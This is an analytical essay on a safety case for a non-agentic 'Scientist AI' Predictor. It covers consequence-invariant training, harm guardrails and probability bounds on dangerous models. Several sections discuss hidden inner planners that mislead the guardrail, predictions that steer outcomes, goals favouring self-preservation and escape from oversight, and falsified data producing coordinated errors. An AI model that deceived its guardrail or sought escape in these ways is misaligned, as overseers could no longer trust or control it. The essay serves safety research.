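Most text records what someone said, and what they said may be false. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite almost all the training text as "communication acts", each with its source, venue and date. If a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the data would record only that the claim appears on that page. Whether the claim is true remains an unknown that the Predictor has to judge from all the evidence.

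The probability that a claim is true can differ from the probability that people will assert it. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Engineers call a sound bridge sound 90 percent of the time but, because the owner pays them, also call an unsound one sound 60 percent of the time. If one engineer has called this bridge sound, the probability that it is sound is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The probability that a second engineer with the same habits will also call it sound is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. A system that learns only to predict what people say next would use the first probability only to calculate the second.

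The training data will rarely contain a direct measurement of the bridge's condition. Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer, which generates the system's hypotheses, must therefore include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. The Predictor assigns that explanation a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the explanation accounts for the records. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the best explanations, because one fact about a bridge can explain many people's reports, while a model without that fact has to account for each report separately. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test. They also give requirements for rewriting the data, but no finished algorithm.

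*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* illustrates a possible failure by comparing two models that share a world model and a method of deduction. One turns the deduced facts directly into an answer, and the other works out what a human would say and outputs that. If a small circuit can predict the engineers' words without estimating the bridge's condition, it could save gates by reporting 0.78 for both queries. But if Bengio and colleagues are right that the fact is the most economical explanation of those words, the circuit has already computed 0.6 on the way to 0.78 and needs almost no extra gates to answer honestly.

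The Explainer also helps when the system answers queries. Suppose the query is whether a dam will fail, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the core is cracked". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5 and puts the chance of failure at 0.6 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, which averages to 0.31. A hidden planner trying to report 0.02 would have to deny that the core is cracked or that a crack makes failure likely, and people could check either denial against inspection records. But this works only if the Explainer proposes the statement about the crack, and the Predictor can also answer without any such statement.

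### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who has to predict the result of his own World Cup match. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A predictor that gained from being right about events it influences would have a similar incentive.

Bengio and colleagues remove this incentive by restricting what can affect training. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not favour a Predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. The dataset stays fixed during a training run. People can add later observations of an answer's effects only to a new dataset for a later run.

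The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats the release of an answer as an outside intervention, so the release changes its estimates of the future but not of the past.

Accuracy alone would not prevent steering. In an example based on one in the paper, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. A Predictor announces the probability that the next step will be up, and any announcement from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true probability. The Predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Every announcement would be correct, and together they would drive the number towards 10.

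The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Take any relabelling of possible futures that preserves their prior probabilities and leaves the past alone. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answer to a query and to its relabelled version. In the example, swapping up with down gives the condition

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z),

where z is the current number. The Predictor that aims for 10 announces 3/4 at both 5 and −5, which breaks the rule. But a Predictor that aims for 0 announces 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5, and this satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition gives no protection against steering towards a target that the relabelling leaves in place.

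They prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly won't be, because its errors will be lopsided, so they instead require the training process to treat each Predictor and its relabelled version alike. They call this requirement strong and hard to test, and say it may need relaxing. Ordinary neural networks probably don't meet it exactly, since their architecture makes some functions easier to learn than their relabelled versions. Selecting for small circuits can also violate it, because a relabelled function may need many more gates. The main safety theorem doesn't use this requirement, but the argument for one of the theorem's assumptions does.

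### What counts as dangerous

The Predictor's answers pass through the guardrail described earlier, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by too much. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55 percent chance of success. The guardrail then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

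Bengio and colleagues define danger over a whole deployment. For a harmful event H, the added risk from a Predictor Q is

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | deploy Q behind the guardrail) − logit P_n(H | release nothing),

or zero if this is negative. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit A_safe, which the designers choose. If the probability of harm is 0.001 with no answers released and 0.003 with the Predictor deployed, the added risk is about 1.1, so Q is dangerous if the limit is 1.

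Limiting the effect of each answer does not necessarily limit their combined effect. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all stay below a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects add up, they multiply the odds of harm by e^4, or about 55. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that even a perfect Predictor would stay within A_safe when deployed behind the guardrail.

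The definition uses the posterior's probability of harm, so a Predictor cannot avoid the label by reporting that harm is unlikely, but the definition does not detect errors in the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior dominated by a malicious agent would also assign a high probability to that agent causing harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good reply if the hypothesis describes an agent acting in our world. It does not cover the strategists Xu describes, because a hypothesis about them predicts whatever they choose to broadcast, including that no harm will follow.

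### The bound

The training objective J measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, and it is zero only if the two match on every query. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of J into narrow intervals called loss bands, so the Predictors within one band are about equally far from the posterior overall.

Before training, developers give the network random weights, which makes some Predictors more likely than others. For each loss band, take the Predictors that this random initialization can put there, weighted by their probability, and find the fraction that are dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise these fractions, and C_bad is a number such that training never multiplies the fraction in any band by more than C_bad. The theorem says that at every step of training,

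probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

These invented figures show how it works:

| Loss band | Dangerous at initialization | Increase from training | Dangerous after training | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.000001 | 2 times | 0.000002 | 10% |
| Middle | 0.00001 | 10 times | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Low | 0.0001 | 50 times | 0.005 | 60% |

Here R_shell is 0.0001 and C_bad is 50, so the bound, C_bad · R_shell, is 0.005. The actual probability is the average of the fourth column, weighted by the fifth, which is about 0.003. The general proof uses the same weighted average. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad · R_shell, so the average over the bands cannot be higher.

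This part is a valid proof. It assumes that training cannot reach any group of Predictors to which initialization gives zero probability, and that C_bad is finite. With a finite number of bands, the second assumption follows from the first, because a fraction can never exceed 1. The hard part is showing that C_bad · R_shell is small. If C_bad were 10,000 in the example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small enough, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

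They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if a perfect Predictor is safe behind the guardrail, the trained one becomes safe in the limit. Likewise, a minimal circuit that is allowed no error is honest on every query it must answer. The theorem is meant for Predictors that still make errors, and Hubinger's argument also concerns those Predictors.

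### Harm that takes many errors

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that are unlikely to result from one ordinary mistake. The Predictor would have to make either many errors in its guardrail judgments or very large ones. In the mental-health chatbot example, severe harm requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 safety-critical turns. Suppose that in a given loss band, 1 percent of Predictors make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

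0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They give this figure only to convey the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

Their reply about inner optimizers relies on this kind of rarity. Whether the errors come from an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation, or an explanation that involves a hidden strategist, sustained harm requires a particular pattern of errors on guardrail queries. They argue that few Predictors at any level of loss have that pattern. An inner optimizer's planning could instead appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find it. They concede that such an audit might miss knowledge that a network cannot put into words.

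An appendix supports the claim of rarity with geometry. It represents a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each of d queries, of which m matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harmful queries receive an average share m/d of the total squared error. The probability that they receive a larger share, v or more, is at most

exp[−(d/2) · D(v, m/d)],

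where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Suppose there are a million queries, 10,000 of them matter, and harm requires 2 percent of the total error to fall on them, twice the expected share. The probability is then at most about 10^−850.

Low loss helps because a Predictor with little total error must concentrate a larger share of that error on the harmful queries to do the same damage. If those queries have enough weight in J, no Predictor with loss below a certain level can be dangerous.

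Real networks need not spread their errors evenly, so Bengio and colleagues add correction terms. The dangerous fraction in a loss band after training is at most

exp[K_train + K_init + log N − G].

G measures the geometric rarity, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K_init measures how much random initialization favours these patterns compared with an even spread, and K_train measures how much training then favours them through features it can detect, such as gradients.

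In the million-query example, G is about 1,957. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train and log N to grow at most linearly with the number of harmful queries, which is 10,000 here. At a fifth of a unit per harmful query, they would total 2,000 and cancel G. With a billion queries and the same required share of 2 percent, G would be about 66 million and corrections of this size would hardly matter, so the geometric argument is very strong if K_init is also small.

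### One cause behind many errors

K_init is where the minimal-circuit argument applies. To be accurate on a vast range of queries with limited size, a network has to answer many of them with the same machinery, so one fault can affect thousands of answers. If one in a million of the networks in some loss band contains a planner that misleads the guardrail whenever this serves its goal, R_shell is at least one in a million, whether the planner has to make ten errors or 10,000. In the million-query example, K_init would then have to be about 1,943 if the other corrections were zero, enough to cancel nearly all of the geometric rarity.

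Suppose an accurate, honest reasoner requires particular values for 10,000 bits of the network's weights and leaves the rest free. Random initialization then produces it with probability 2^−10,000. If adding a dangerous planner fixes 20 more bits, the dangerous version is about a millionth as common. A network that made the chatbot's 10,000 errors separately, each with probability 1 in 100, would need about 66,000 extra bits fixed, so nearly all the dangerous networks in the band would contain a planner. If the dangerous reasoner instead needed 10 bits fewer than the honest one, it would be 1,024 times as common, and R_shell would be close to 1.

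These figures are invented, but they show that rarity within a low-loss band depends, like the argument about simplicity priors, on how much it takes to specify an honest reasoner compared with a dangerous one. Counting the ways to make errors does not settle that comparison. Drawing random networks would not settle it either, because accurate ones would practically never turn up.

Splitting the bound into two factors does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose 1 percent of general reasoners are dangerous, no other Predictors in the band are, and training produces only reasoners. If reasoners make up a millionth of the band at initialization, the dangerous fraction starts at 10^−8 and training multiplies it by a million. If reasoners fill the band from the start, the fraction starts at 0.01 and training leaves it unchanged. The bound is 0.01 in both cases. The risk depends on what fraction of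 the reasoners that training produces are dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues could reasonably reply that Hubinger's proof needs only one task on which the inner search returns a deceptive model, while a dangerous Predictor has to get a harm past the guardrail. The planner in the bridge example exists for a single task, and the circuit runs a new search for the guardrail query. That search would have to find another planner with a compatible goal, and this would have to happen in many different contexts. Since the Predictor has no memory between queries, the planners could not pass plans to one another. If their goals varied from query to query, most of their errors would not advance a common goal.

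This makes Hubinger's conclusion considerably less alarming for the Predictor. But planners could coordinate without memory, because the same search running on similar contexts could return much the same planner each time, just as copies of a program behave alike without communicating. Determining how similar the planners' goals would be requires evidence beyond the experiments with linear rules.

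Penalizing incoherence would also make deception harder for the Predictor. Whether a dam is sound affects the right answers to questions about its cracks, its expected repairs and the safety of the town below, so a false claim that it is sound could contradict honest answers to those questions. Bengio and colleagues expect J to penalize such contradictions, as well as contradictions among paraphrases and translations. To avoid them, a planner would have to keep its false answers consistent, and so deviate from the posterior on many more queries. A minimal circuit could deviate this much only if those queries had little weight.

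### Goals that training does not reward

LawZero concludes from consequence-invariance that its training "does not produce a schemer". That would follow if rewarding consequences were the only way to produce one, but Hubinger describes another. In the example with mushrooms, rivers and bridges, selection did not depend on what happened after anyone used an answer, and it still selected a circuit whose inner search found a planner.

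Bengio and colleagues argue more carefully that without a reward for consequences, training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors, so any increase in their number must come from accidental correlations with properties that training can detect. A capacity for general reasoning could be one such property. If training favours it because it improves accuracy, and planners are an occasional by-product, then training also favours planners, even though it does not reward the consequences of their actions.

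The podcast host Robert Wiblin, writing about his interview with Bengio, compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison is fair for most queries, but it is less reassuring for queries about agents, because predicting the weather never requires working out how a fraudster would deceive an auditor.

Still, ignoring the consequences of answers during training removes a source of danger. Suppose two planners predict equally well, but one is better at manipulating people. Training that rewarded people's resulting behaviour would select the more manipulative planner, and each round could make it better at manipulation. Training only for honest posteriors would favour neither, because their predictions are equally good.

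The symmetry condition also offers some protection, but less when more goals lead to H. Suppose eight possible goals are relabelled versions of one another. If initialization and training both treat them alike, and 80 percent of training runs produce a Predictor with one of them, each goal appears in 10 percent of runs. Training can still favour Predictors that have some goal, even though it cannot favour a particular one. If only one of the eight leads to H, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is 0.1. But Bengio and colleagues themselves cite the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain power, so if H is escape from human oversight, all eight goals might lead to it. The probability would then be 0.8.

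The best reply for Bengio and colleagues is Cohen and Hutter's argument that a reasoner will model only the current computation. If training never responds to effects in the outside world, it doesn't favor reasoners that model more than that computation. Long-term scheming is therefore less likely in a reasoner that developed during training, though not necessarily in a planner that an inner search assembles for a single query.

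The theorem also applies less well to crude upstream aims. The flood model that tracks official records makes errors in a harmful pattern only if the falsified records form such a pattern. A dam owner who falsified many safety records could therefore produce coordinated errors without any planner in the network. The argument doesn't cover this attack, because it excludes data that someone has deliberately arranged to cause harm.

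### What the safety case excludes

Bengio and colleagues exclude many other problems, including misuse of an honest Predictor, mistakes from too little data or computation, and interactions between Predictors. They describe some structural defences against hostile queries but leave the analysis to later work. The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being the safe option, which it may not be in an emergency. Designers have to specify the harmful event themselves, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve alignment on its own.

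LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. This is more accurate than LawZero's flat statement that the training produces no schemers. The release adds that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

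Critics of earlier versions had already raised the problem of agency outside the network. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. An honest Predictor could give that answer without having any goal of its own. A guardrail could withhold the recommendation, but only if the designers' definition of harm covered the agent and the Predictor judged the risk correctly.

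The same essay argues that a system cannot learn which events cause which unless it acts or makes assumptions about causes. A commenter replies that some useful assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes usually come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues restrict their causal models to fit the order of events, and they expect the data to include experiments people have run. Their critic thinks the order of events will not reveal much about causes. If so, the Predictor may be less useful than they hope, but that would not give it a hidden goal. The separation of claims from facts is meant to address the essay's other concern, that training on human writing brings back malicious characters.

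*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes the earlier harm bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, not the 2026 theorem. The earlier bound requires the true theory of the world to be among the system's hypotheses, with positive prior probability. The note objects that checking this for an open-ended system is as hard as the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. Bengio and colleagues still make a similar assumption in their 2026 argument for accuracy. The 2026 theorem doesn't need that assumption because it measures danger by the posterior. But a version of the objection applies to C_bad, since the assumption that training does not greatly favour dangerous Predictors is close to the conclusion that training rarely produces them.

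The note also says that no theorem about training can stop people from adding the software that turns a predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be agentic, but they want any agency to be in code that people can inspect. In their design, the Predictor also checks whether the agent's actions are safe, which makes a hidden goal inside the Predictor more serious.

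Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands, especially those where training usually ends. They could also check whether gradients or other features that training responds to predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would only limit how common they could be. For example, if researchers tested 1,000 independently trained networks, could recognize every dangerous one, and found none, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such networks are dangerous.
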